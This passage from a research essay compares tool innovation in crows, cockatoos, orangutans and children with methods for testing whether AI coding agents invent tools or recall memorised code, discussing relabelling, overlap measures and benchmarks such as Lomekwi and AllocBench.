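Hand-raising lets researchers record what a bird has learned, but it doesn't remove inherited tendencies. In 2005 Ben Kenward and colleagues reported that hand-raised New Caledonian crows made and used tools without meeting an adult of their species. Even if Betty had grown up in a laboratory, she could have inherited a tendency to bend sticks.

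Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017), in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, therefore looked for a species that doesn't habitually make tools or build nests. They chose Goffin's cockatoo, an Indonesian parrot that nests in existing tree holes. In more than 1,800 recordings of wild birds feeding, the team had seen no sign of habitual tool use.

The 13 birds had grown up in captivity and could make straight stick tools, but had no experience with bendable materials or hooks. Before the test, each bird watched a person wrap wire and string around a pen, so it could see that only the wire kept its shape. It then had 15 minutes to get a piece of cashew that sat in a bucket at the bottom of a tube, with a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string nearby.

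After this first attempt, birds in the experienced group received a ready-made hook next to the tube. In a later phase, the hook was already caught in the bucket's handle and they only had to pull. Between these easier trials, the birds tried again with the straight pipe cleaner. The control group had a similar number of chances to handle the apparatus but never received a hook.

None of the 13 birds succeeded on the first trial. Three eventually bent hooks and got the food: Fini and Figaro from the experienced group, and Moneypenny from the control group. Moneypenny first succeeded in her ninth session and did so consistently from the sixteenth. Figaro succeeded in only six of his 21 attempts.

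The cockatoos' slow start is evidence that they had no ready-made routine, since a bird with one would probably have succeeded sooner. Moneypenny's success also shows that a cockatoo can make a hook without having used one. The comparison between the groups is weak evidence of how much experience helps, because it rests on two birds in one group and one in the other.

The slow start also makes trial and error more plausible. Moneypenny had bent the wire into hook-like shapes in seven of the eight sessions before her first success, and Laumer and colleagues admit that she may have begun bending it out of frustration. They doubt that the rest happened by chance, because a bird had to bend the wire only at the tip, turn the tool around, catch the handle and keep pulling, with no reward until the end. Every bird had also seen a person bend wire, although not into a hook.

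Orangutans were much faster. In *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018) gave five captive adults a similar test, and two of them made a hook and got the food on their first trial. One, Pini, took under two minutes, but she had used a rigid metal hook in an earlier experiment. The other, Padana, had no such experience and took a little over five minutes. Wild orangutans use many tools, though nobody has reported that they habitually make hooks. But they build sleeping nests, so the objection about nest-building applies to them too.

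Human children find the problem surprisingly hard. Only about 5% of children under five and about half of eight-year-olds solved it, even though the researchers had let them handle the wire and find out that it bends. Most four-year-olds could pick out the hook as the right tool when offered a choice, and nearly all the children succeeded after watching someone make a hook. They seem to have had the relevant knowledge but been unable to combine it, so an agent whose training covered every part of a tool may still have had to work out how to combine them.

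Laumer's team and Rutz's disagree more about what to call Betty's behavior than about what she did. The cockatoo paper argues that innovation almost always draws on existing skills, and the orangutan paper still counts Betty's hooks as innovative because she applied an old action to a new problem and a new material. It remains uncertain how much of the solution came from the old routine. An evaluator faces the same uncertainty when an agent adapts a remembered decoder to an unfamiliar file.

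### Solutions that nobody has to copy

An animal may also be able to produce a behaviour that it has neither performed nor seen. *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) defends the idea that each species has a set of such behaviours, which individuals can reinvent without another animal to copy if the circumstances are right. Tennie and others proposed this idea in 2009 to explain why neighbouring apes often behave alike. On this account, a young chimpanzee that sees another near nuts and stones may be drawn to the same place and work out nut-cracking for itself.

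Experiments with naive animals offer some support. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* describes captive chimpanzees that developed a technique known from the wild without seeing it demonstrated. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* attributes latent solutions to a mixture of genes and environment, sometimes with complex cognition as well, so they need not be instincts.

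The stronger claim, that apes do not copy techniques from one another at all, is disputed. One recent challenge is *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, whose title states its main finding.

Tennie and colleagues illustrate their idea with a variation on the telephone game, in which players whisper a sentence down a line and errors build up. In their version, the players pass on only a tap on the shoulder. Each player has a separate helper, who responds to the tap by whispering "The fox jumps over the fence" to that player. All the players end up with almost the same sentence, so an observer who judged by similarity alone would wrongly conclude that they had copied it from each other.

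Similar code can mislead an evaluator in the same way. If an agent's function resembles a published one, the agent may have recalled it or arrived at the obvious solution independently. Two programmers who have never met may write nearly identical functions for reading a date, because there are few sensible ways to do it.

### Searching for the tool in existing code

Developers train models on public text and also reward them for solving large numbers of programming tasks, so a model may have learned a routine that no document contains. During a test, the agent can also use any installed packages, stored skills or internet access that the harness provides.

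The most direct check is to search existing code for the tool. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this for whole programs. In its benchmark, an agent must build a program from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. Each of the 186 specifications describes the behaviour of a real project whose public source code the model may have seen in training.

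To measure copying, Ding and colleagues split the agent's program and the original into tokens, which here are small units of code such as names and symbols. They then listed every run of twelve consecutive tokens in each program. If *G* is the collection of runs from the agent's program and *R* the collection from the original, the overlap is

|*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|,

the share of the agent's runs that also occur in the original. An agent whose program has 1,000 runs, 600 of them also in the original, scores 60%.

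Three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, each scored above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks and above 75% on 8 to 13. Their highest scores were about 98%. Eight of the other ten models never exceeded 50%. Retrieval on this scale is therefore possible in strong agents of 2026, but it varies widely between models and affects a minority of tasks.

Copying did not reliably lead to success. Fable 5's success rate was about the same whether or not its overlap on a task was above 50%. On tasks with overlap above 50%, Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher than on its other tasks, and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. A program had to pass every hidden test, so one misremembered detail could make it fail. An evaluator can't assume that a failed tool was original or that a successful one was copied.

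The measure can miss copying. If an agent reproduced a program from memory but changed one token in every twelve, the measured overlap would be zero. The measure can also suggest copying where there was none, especially for short tools. A 98% match across a whole project is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but a close match on a 20-line decoder could be.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) applied a similar check to tasks in which agents reorganize existing code. The agents' solutions overlapped with the published ones much less than verbatim memorization would produce, which the paper treats as a good sign but not proof that the agents hadn't memorized them. The agents also had internet access during these runs, so they could have looked up solutions online.

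Searching is easier when the developer publishes the training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between the output of its open OLMo models and the text they were trained on. With such a model, an evaluator can check whether the training data contained an exact copy of a tool. A match doesn't establish that the model used that copy, and the search will miss a version with different names. Results from an open model are also weak evidence about the strongest commercial models, whose training data remain private.

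Some researchers without access to a model's training data estimate exposure from popularity. *The Recall Trap* (2026), which studies how to choose the code shown to a model for fixing a bug, measured popularity by a project's stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. If memorization had produced the paper's main result, the effect should have been larger for more popular projects, but the correlation between popularity and the effect was only about 0.12. The paper calls this weak evidence because every project in the benchmark was popular, and models may have memorized parts of all of them.

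### New tasks and invented formats

An evaluator can avoid the search by using tasks that appeared after the model's training ended, such as fixing a newly reported bug, because the model can't have memorized their published solutions. But it may have seen the same solutions applied to older problems. A bug reported last week may need the same repair as hundreds of earlier ones, and a new logger may use a file layout from the 1990s. Such tasks also go out of date, since the next model's training data may include them.

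An evaluator could rule out recall of the exact tool by inventing formats or rules for the test. For example, if the evaluator designs a new logger format and keeps it private, no decoder for it exists anywhere. The agent could still recall a decoder for a similar format, because people who invent formats tend to use familiar parts, such as a label at the start, records of equal length, and a timestamp before each reading. A format that a language model designed for the evaluator may be even more conventional.

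An evaluator can test how conventional a format is by describing the task to the agent, withholding the files, and asking it to write a decoder anyway. Anything the agent gets right must come from general knowledge, the description or luck. If half of these blind decoders work, success with the files present is poor evidence of construction. The evaluator can also randomize the format, for instance by drawing the order and size of the fields from a large set of possibilities, so that a typical layout is no more likely than an odd one.

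### Changing the names

*Relabelling* means replacing the meaningful names in a task with arbitrary ones while keeping everything else the same, as Kambhampati's group did with Blocks World. A drop in performance suggests that the agent relied on remembered associations with the names.

The most detailed recent use of relabelling on coding agents involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. An agent has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. The benchmark has been a standard measure of coding ability, but the projects are well known and the correct repairs are public. According to *SWE Atlas*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of such concerns, and Anthropic screened it for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the suspect problems from its headline results.

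Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first measured what models remembered. They gave each model a problem's identification number and a few fragments of the bug report, but no code, and then revealed more of the report in stages. Human experts checked each answer for details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed clear evidence of memory on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing because the weakest evidence counted toward the 65% was the name of the file or function that needed changing, which a programmer who knows the project could sometimes infer from the report.

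Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects. Their software consistently renamed files, functions and other parts of the code. For instance, it could turn `QuerySet`, a name from the web framework Django, into `LedgerSuite`. The software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the underlying program ran as before. The researchers also reworded the bug reports, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behaviour.

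With all four changes in place, the success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The researchers tested each change separately on three of the models. New names alone lowered success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the report lowered them by at most two. Benchmark designers who only paraphrase their questions will therefore remove little of the advantage from familiarity.

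A model could score lower after relabelling even if it hadn't memorized the project, because good names tell a programmer what code does. Someone who had never heard of Django could guess that a `QuerySet` is a set of database results, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of losing useful information, Chen and colleagues relabelled 110 tasks in the same way, using tasks that people created after one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, was released.

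| Tasks given to GPT-5.4-mini | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions | Increase in text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% | 255% |
| 110 newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% | 22% |

If the disguise lowered success mainly by removing useful information, it should have lowered success on the newer tasks too. The success rate on those tasks did not change, which supports memory as the explanation for much of the drop on the older ones. But the model solved only 19 of the 110 newer tasks (17.3%). A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant four or five fewer solved tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small. The increases in effort are more informative because they draw on every task, not only the few the model solved. Still, this comparison used a single small model, and the newer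 tasks were much harder for it even without the disguise.

Researchers can also remove information instead of disguising it. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), which tests models on how a project's code works, removes the written documentation on the grounds that models are most likely to have memorized it. It then estimates the role of memory by comparing a model's answers across three test conditions.

### Familiar structure under new names

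Renaming does not change the structure of a problem. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bug made Django replace a method that the user had written with one it generated itself. With the original names, the agent went almost straight to the faulty code and needed 37 actions. In the disguised project it needed 217, mostly to explore, but it submitted the same repair.

The agent may have worked out the repair from the code, or it may have searched until it found something that resembled the Django bug it remembered and then applied the known solution. The disguise had left in place the names of Python's own functions and outside libraries, along with most of the project's organization. Both explanations predict the same repair, so the result cannot distinguish between them.

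A simpler example is a text game in which a "wug" blocks a doorway and a "dax" lies in another room. The agent carries the dax to the wug, uses it to clear the doorway, and walks through. The invented words have no useful associations, but the agent has probably read about thousands of games in which a portable object removes an obstacle. It can recognize the dax as a key and the wug as a lock from what they do. If it then writes a script that collects every loose object and tries each one on each obstacle, the script may be a standard solution to key-and-lock puzzles, rewritten with the new words.

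To find out whether the agent is relying on a routine it already knew, the evaluator has to change how the objects work. For example, the doorway might open only when the dax and the agent are in different rooms. An agent that follows the key-and-lock routine will carry the dax to the wug, and the doorway will stay closed. An agent that attends to what happens may notice that the doorway opens whenever it leaves the dax in another room.

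## Checking whether the agent makes a tool when it needs one

Rutz and colleagues found that the experiment with Betty lacked a control task that she could have solved with straight wire. Bending the wire in that task too would suggest that she habitually bent any pliable stick before using it, while leaving it straight would suggest that she made her hooks in response to the bucket.

Other experiments come close to this control. Betty also used sticks, bamboo skewers and thin dowels in tests of tool choice, and nobody reported that she tried to bend them, but those materials hardly bend. In another experiment, five of eight wild-caught crows bent the artificially straight shafts of sticks that already had hooks. The curve may still have helped them, for instance by bringing the hook into the centre of the bird's view, so researchers need to know what a modification does before they call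 it unnecessary.

An evaluator can give an AI agent the logger task in two versions, one without any program that opens the files and one with a working decoder in the folder. An agent that writes a script equally often in both is probably following a habit, while one that writes a script mainly when the decoder is missing is sensitive to whether it needs one.

This control can rule out a fixed habit of building, but it can't establish where the tool came from. An agent that reproduces a published decoder from memory whenever it lacks one, and otherwise builds nothing, would pass. The evaluator should also make clear that no more files will follow, because an agent that expects many more may have good reason to write its own version.

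### Crows that join short pieces

In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues tested whether crows would make a tool when they needed one. Eight wild-caught crows first learned to push food out of a transparent box with long dowels. The researchers then replaced the dowels with hollow syringe barrels and thinner solid pieces, all too short to reach the food. Four of the eight crows pushed a thin piece into a hollow one and used the longer tool to get the food. Each had handled the pieces for about four to six minutes in total.

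The researchers then added a second track, close enough to reach with a single short piece. Each of the four successful crows had twelve trials with food in the far track and twelve with food in the near one. The birds tried a joined tool first in 79% of the far trials (38 of 48) and 29% of the near trials (14 of 48). All four did so more often in the far trials, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them.

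By then, the crows had got food many times by joining pieces. If they were joining pieces out of fixed habit, they should have done so in the near trials too, so the result is decent evidence against this. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the crows had practised on both tracks before the test with short and long dowels that could not be joined, and may have learned then that the far track requires a long tool.

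The test also doesn't explain how the crows first thought of joining the pieces. A bird might have jammed two pieces together by accident while looking for food inside a syringe barrel, as it would in a natural hole. Von Bayern and colleagues doubt this, because the birds pushed the pieces together slowly and firmly, whereas a crow searching a hole probes with quick up-and-down movements. They still describe the mental processes involved as opaque.

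In the last phase, the pieces were so short that two together could not reach the food. Mango, one of the three crows tested, tried from the first trial to add a third piece, and from the fourth trial he made three-piece tools firm enough to use. He also made some with four pieces. In the earlier test, the other two birds had built tools only, or mostly, when they needed them, but now they kept making two-piece tools that were too short.

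### Cockatoos and the size of the tool

An experimenter can also vary the size of the tool a task requires. Auersperg, Köck and colleagues (2018), in *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths*, gave six Goffin's cockatoos sheets of cardboard and a box with food inside. To make a tool, a bird bites a row of marks along the edge of the sheet and tears off the strip, so a longer tool takes more work.

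The first strips that the birds cut and inserted averaged 13.4 cm when the food was 16 cm away and 11.9 cm when it was 4 cm away. These averages exclude strips that ran the full 20 cm of the sheet, which the birds also made more often for the distant food. The birds adjusted the length only crudely, since a strip of about 5 cm would have reached the near food. They had practised with food at 10 cm, and some may have kept the length they learned then. Chewing to the end of the sheet also takes more biting but less attention than judging a distance.

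The birds did not adjust the width. Their first tool succeeded 97% of the time with an opening 2 cm across, but 7% of the time with a 1 cm opening. All the successes with the 1 cm opening came from Fini, who had the smallest beak of the six birds. A cockatoo braces the cardboard in the curve of its upper beak as it cuts, which makes strips roughly as wide as that part of the beak is long. Beak size may therefore have limited how narrow the birds could make their tools, so these results don't establish that cockatoos understand length but not width.

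A harness that cuts off long replies could likewise keep an agent's scripts short for easy and hard problems alike.

### Using tools and inventing them

Children can use spoons and rakes in their second year, but the hook experiments showed that most cannot invent a simple hook until years later. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, found that eight-year-olds performed at a mature level. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, pooled the later studies and estimated that half of children do not succeed until about nine and a half. They use the term *innovation gap* for the delay between learning a solution from others and finding it alone.

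A child who leaves the pipe cleaner straight may not have thought of making a hook, or may think they aren't allowed to bend it. *Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?* (Cutting, Apperly and Beck, 2011) tested the second explanation with 92 children. A puppet told some of them that it had things that could help, and told the others that they could make something with the things. The instruction made no detectable difference. Overall, 3 of 44 four- and five-year-olds and 20 of 48 six- and seven-year-olds made a working hook.

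Other aids have also failed, including time to explore the materials, clear ownership of them, and prompts to try another strategy. A lack of general inventiveness does not seem to explain the difficulty either. Beck, Williams and colleagues (2016) found in *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* that children who could think of many uses for a brick or a blanket were no more likely to make the hook.

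Cutting and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult because it is an ill-structured problem, meaning that the child knows the starting point and the goal but has to work out the steps between them. Colbourne and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a task that didn't require making a tool. To solve their puzzle box, the child had to hold a gate open with one ready-made stick while poking with another, and none of the 33 five-year-olds worked this out.

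A high score on a benchmark that supplies the tools is therefore weak evidence that a model would invent one. Cutting's experiment is also a useful template for testing agents. When a subject doesn't build a tool, the experimenter can change the instructions and see whether it starts to.

### Tools that an agent doesn't need

Researchers have applied the no-need control to agents most directly in studies of tool use. For *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for a fact about an invented place, which only the tool can supply. Six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families could call a tool or answer directly.

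The models called tools far too often. On 750 easy tasks, the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, but often on hard tasks as well as easy ones. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much for each call avoided on a hard task as for each call avoided on an easy one.

Sun and colleagues then had each model answer every task without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for the tasks it failed. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task needed a tool from the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier rated the first as more likely to need one 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

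The paper's title calls this knowledge, which may be too strong. A classifier could do well by detecting the size of the numbers in a question or the type of problem, even if the model has no estimate of its own ability. But the information was present in the models, and their behaviour did not reflect it. An agent that uses a tool it doesn't need may therefore still register, in some form, that the task is easy.

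### Lomekwi

The tool-making systems described at the start, such as LATM and CREATOR, instruct the model to make a tool. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a text game designed to measure whether a model makes one without being told to. The tool is optional in the game, which is named after an archaeological site known for very early stone tools.

The agent is in a vault with *n* locked doors and has to open them all within a fixed number of actions. Examining a door takes one action and produces a shard of one of *T* types and a key to a random door, often a key the agent already has. Using a key on its door takes another action, but picking things up takes none. The agent can also use an action to combine two objects. One pair of shard types makes a machine, and using the machine on any door produces the key to that door. The instructions list the action "combine"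 but do not mention the machine.

An agent can therefore win by examining doors until it has every key, which Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call grinding, or by building the machine. They set the budget so that grinding would be possible but risky. When the agent still lacks *k* of the *n* keys, an examination finds a new one with probability *k*/*n*, so the next new key takes *n*/*k* examinations on average. Adding these up from *k* = *n* to *k* = 1 gives *nH*ₙ, where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Opening the doors takes *n* more actions. The budget is 1.2 times this total, rounded down:

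*B* = ⌊1.2(*nH*ₙ + *n*)⌋

With ten doors, *H*₁₀ is about 2.93, so grinding takes 29.3 + 10 = 39.3 actions on average, and the budget is 47. Opening the doors takes ten actions, which leaves 37 examinations, enough to find all ten keys about 81% of the time.

Building is safer. Four types of shard make (4 × 3)/2 = 6 possible pairs. Even if the agent tries all six and spends two actions per door getting and using the key, it has 47 − 6 − 20 = 21 actions left for finding shards, which is enough to find all four types about 99% of the time.

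### Splitting success into parts

A win rate alone would not distinguish an agent that builds from one that grinds. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues therefore record whether the agent ever held the right shards, whether it built the machine, and whether it won. They define five quantities:

- *C*, curiosity, is the probability that the agent holds the right shards.
- *R*, recognition, is the probability that it builds the machine, given that it holds them.
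- *E*, efficiency, is the probability that it wins, given that it has built the machine.
- *G* is the probability that it wins without building.
- *S*, success, is the probability that it wins by either route.

Every win happens either with the machine or without it, so *S* = P(win and build) + *G*. The probability of winning with the machine is P(build) × *E*. An agent can't build the machine without holding the shards, so P(build) = *C* × *R*. Putting these together gives

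*S* = *CRE* + *G*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent plays 100 games. It holds the right shards in 90 (*C* = 0.9), builds the machine in 45 of those (*R* = 0.5), and wins 36 of the 45 (*E* = 0.8). It also wins 30 games without the machine (*G* = 0.3), so *S* = 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. A second agent also holds the shards in 90 games but builds the machine in only nine. It wins all nine, and 57 other games without the machine. Its success is also 0.09 + 0.57 = 0.66, although its recognition (*R*) is only 0.1.

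The names of these quantities overstate what the game measures. The agent has no information about which shards fit together or what they would make, so it can find the machine only by trying pairs. With two types of shard, there is only one pair to try. A high *R* therefore means that the agent readily tries combinations. It may do so because it has had an insight about the vault or because it habitually combines everything.

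### Choosing meaningless names

A model that already knows a game's recipes doesn't need to discover them. In Voyager, for example, GPT-4 knew from its training that zombies in Minecraft drop rotten flesh. *Lomekwi* therefore gives the doors, keys, shards and machine new random labels in every game.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues compared three kinds of label by having Claude Opus play 40 games with each.

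| Labels | Example | Games won | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The model invented objects and rules |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The model lost track of what it held |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | Neither problem appeared |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and in one session the model responded as if it were playing one. It made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then a "rune-sphere" that would reset the vault. The difference between 24 and 26 wins is too small to matter, so the reason to prefer single letters to nonsense words is what happened in these transcripts.

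An evaluator who had tried only the random strings might have concluded that Opus depended on familiar names, when it was struggling to copy the new ones. Before taking a drop in performance after relabelling as evidence that an agent relied on memory, an evaluator should check that the agent can keep track of the new labels in a task that requires no discovery.

Single-letter names, like the made-up words "wug" and "dax", leave a familiar structure in place. In *Lomekwi*, that structure is a vault with locked doors and an action called "combine". The model may be following a convention of text adventures, so *Lomekwi* is better for measuring whether an agent builds a tool than for finding out where the agent got the idea.

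### Stronger models that build less

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and seven Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model played 180 games, which had nine to eleven doors and two to four types of shard.

Larger models generally won more often and were better at collecting the right shards and at winning once they had the machine. But they were less likely to build it when they held the parts. Opus built the machine less often than Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and Qwen3.5 27B built it less often than Qwen3.5 4B. In a harder version, where the agent first had to make two intermediate parts, Sonnet and Opus again did much worse than Haiku at the first step.

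Larger models tend to build less, but the pattern is not entirely regular. The trend in the published graphs rests on six models, because the graphs leave out four Qwen models that built too rarely for anyone to estimate their efficiency. One of the four was Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest of all, so within that family building seems to rise with size before it falls.

It is also unclear whether the larger models made a mistake. Building is the better strategy for a player who knows the machine exists, but the agent doesn't know this, and it would have to use scarce actions to combine shards when doing so may do nothing. Building also becomes less valuable during the game, because an agent that completes the right pair of shards when it already has eight of the ten keys has little use for a machine that finds keys.

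### Recognition MCP

To study recognition separately, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues created a second environment, Recognition MCP, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model gets a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with names such as "tool_k". All the tools have the same description, which says that calling one "may or may not help". One tool gives the answer, and the others return "no result". The model can try the tools or do the division itself.

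The useless tools all behave identically, so the researchers saved computing time by having every tool return "no result" in each run. They then scored the run once for each tool, as though that tool had been the useful one. A model that tried three of twelve tools got credit for finding the useful one in three of the twelve scored episodes. The recognition score is therefore close to the share of tools that the model tried.

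Qwen3.5 27B found the useful tool in 2% of scored episodes, compared with 29% for Qwen3.5 2B. The larger model called no tools in 154 of its 180 runs and solved 157 of the problems by hand. The smaller model needed the tools because it could solve only 35 by hand.

Adding to the prompt that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which, raised the 27B model's score from 2% to 60% and its average calls per run from 0.2 to 5.6. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 15% to 89%, and Qwen3 32B from 6% to 85%. These models were able to search the tools but mostly didn't without this hint.

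Ignoring the tools was reasonable for Qwen3.5 27B, because it could do the division itself, had been instructed to be efficient, and had no indication that the tools were worth trying. It was not reasonable for Qwen3 32B, which solved none of its 180 problems by hand under the original prompt and still hardly tried the tools. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues think that models of middling ability are overconfident. This would fit the behaviour of Qwen3.5 9B, which called no tool in 80 of 180 runs even after learning that one worked. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred overconfidence from transcripts and counts of tool calls, and did not manipulate the models' confidence directly.

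The hint helped these models, whereas Cutting's instruction did not help children, but the two hints were not equivalent. A model that knows one of the tools works only has to try each in turn, while a child who is told she can make something still has to think of making a hook.

Recognition MCP is weak evidence about tool-making, because the model builds nothing and can learn what a tool does only by calling it. A coding agent usually has documentation and error messages and can roughly predict what a script would do. The experiment also used only open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. With reasoning on, a model might detect that it is bad at long division. *Lomekwi* included stronger models, but Anthropic has since replaced them with more capable ones.

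### Building too soon

Wang and Xu (2026), two members of the same team, found the opposite error with *AllocBench*, which gave models a series of 60 numerical problems of eight types, three common and five rare. A model could write at most three scripts, each of which would handle every later problem of its type. In a parallel version, the model drew coloured balls in the same hidden order and could choose three colours to collect.

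The sensible approach is to wait until a type or colour comes up again before choosing it. With the balls, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly did this, making 4% to 28% of their choices the first time a colour appeared. With the scripts, they made 88% to 100% of their choices the first time a type appeared. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 4% with the balls and 99% with the scripts.

Eagerness lowered the models' scores in these series, partly because Wang and Xu made sure that a rare type came up within the first three problems, which the models could not have known. Wang and Xu calculate that a player with no knowledge of the design would expect 37.0 points from waiting for a second appearance and 36.7 from choosing at once, so writing a script immediately was not foolish. The change in behaviour is more informative, because the models could hold back when choosing colours but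 did not when writing code. Three of the four were already eager in a version that required them to submit code but did not check whether it worked.

A single label such as "reluctant to build" or "eager to build" would therefore misdescribe these models. In the vault, Opus 4.8 left the machine unbuilt more often than a smaller model did, but in *AllocBench* it wrote scripts at nearly every first opportunity.

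### Reporting ability and inclination separately

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its *propensities*, which are systematic tendencies in its behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) informally describes this as the difference between what a subject can do and what it tends to do. Its battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, but none concerns building tools.

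The two call for different mathematics. In a standard model of test performance, the probability of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the subject's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

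σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency to build a tool, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The result is a hill-shaped curve, rescaled so that its peak is 1. For example, *l* would be fairly high for an agent that receives logger files every week, and *u* would be low for an agent that has only a single sum to do.

In their experiments on four other propensities, measuring propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than measuring either alone. An evaluator could measure both for tool-making by using a few versions of the same task.

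| Version of the logger task | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The agent may not write code | How much it needs a tool |
| The instructions tell it to write a decoder | Ability to build |
| It has a free choice and no working decoder | Inclination to build when a tool is needed |
| It has a free choice and a working decoder | Inclination to build when a tool is not needed |
| It has a free choice, no working decoder, and a reminder that it may write scripts | How far its inclination depends on the prompt |

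Suppose two agents each produce a working decoder in 95 of 100 runs when told to. When free to choose, agent A writes one in 60 of 100 runs when it needs it and 10 of 100 when it doesn't, while agent B does so in 90 and 85. The agents are equally able, but A is far more responsive to need, because its rate differs by 50 percentage points between the two situations and B's differs by only 5. Reporting only how often each agent built a decoder when it needed one would hide this and make B look like the better toolmaker. B is still the safer choice for a user who can't do without a decoder. The report should give all of these rates and the number of runs. It should also give the exact wording of the prompts, since one added sentence raised Qwen3.5 27B's rate from 2% to 60%.

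An evaluator testing whether a model could build something dangerous should rely mainly on the runs with instructions, because anyone who misuses the model can supply instructions too. Those runs give only a lower limit on what the model can build, since a better prompt might lead it to build more. For an agent that works unsupervised, the free-choice rates also matter, because they indicate what it is likely to build without being asked.

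The version without code has to be repeated for every new model. Without code, Qwen3.5 2B could not solve most of the long division problems, but the 27B model could do long division, so the tools that the smaller model needed were a distraction for the larger one.

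## Transfer tests with altered problems

An agent that writes a decoder only when it needs one may still be writing it from memory. An evaluator can check by altering the problem and seeing whether the tool changes to match. A *transfer test* is a new problem that shares either the underlying structure or the surface appearance of the old one, but not both. Psychologists developed much of the method with an apparatus called the trap tube, because animals kept solving it by rules that had little to do with how it worked.

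### The trap tube

The trap tube is a clear horizontal tube, open at both ends, with a hole in the middle of its floor and a small closed trap beneath the hole. The experimenter puts food beside the hole and gives the animal a stick. If the food is to the left of the hole, the animal can get it by inserting the stick from the right and pushing the food out of the left end. Inserting the stick from the left pushes the food into the trap.

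*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) gave this problem to four capuchin monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three never did better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials.

Rb had found the rule of putting the stick in the end of the tube farther from the food. This rule always works when the trap is in the middle and the food is next to it, so a monkey that follows it doesn't need to look at the trap. When the researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and could not catch anything, Rb still put the stick in the end farther from the food.

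The distance rule can fail when the trap is off-centre, because the correct end for the stick may then be the one nearer the food. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that two of five chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap. A second experiment ruled out the distance rule for both, and the researchers thought it more likely that the chimpanzees understood how their action led to the outcome. But a chimpanzee could also pass by always pushing food away from the trap, without understanding why this works.

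Daniel Povinelli's team found a chimpanzee that seemed to follow this rule. Once it had learned the task, it kept pushing food away from the trap even after the team turned the tube over. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) quotes Povinelli's conclusion that chimpanzees learn which events go together but "do not appeal to unobservable phenomena" such as force and gravity to explain them.

However, an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave the inverted trap to adult humans, who presumably knew that food could not fall up into it, and they avoided it too. Jelbert et al. (2014) conclude that errors on the trap tube cannot confirm that an animal lacks causal understanding.

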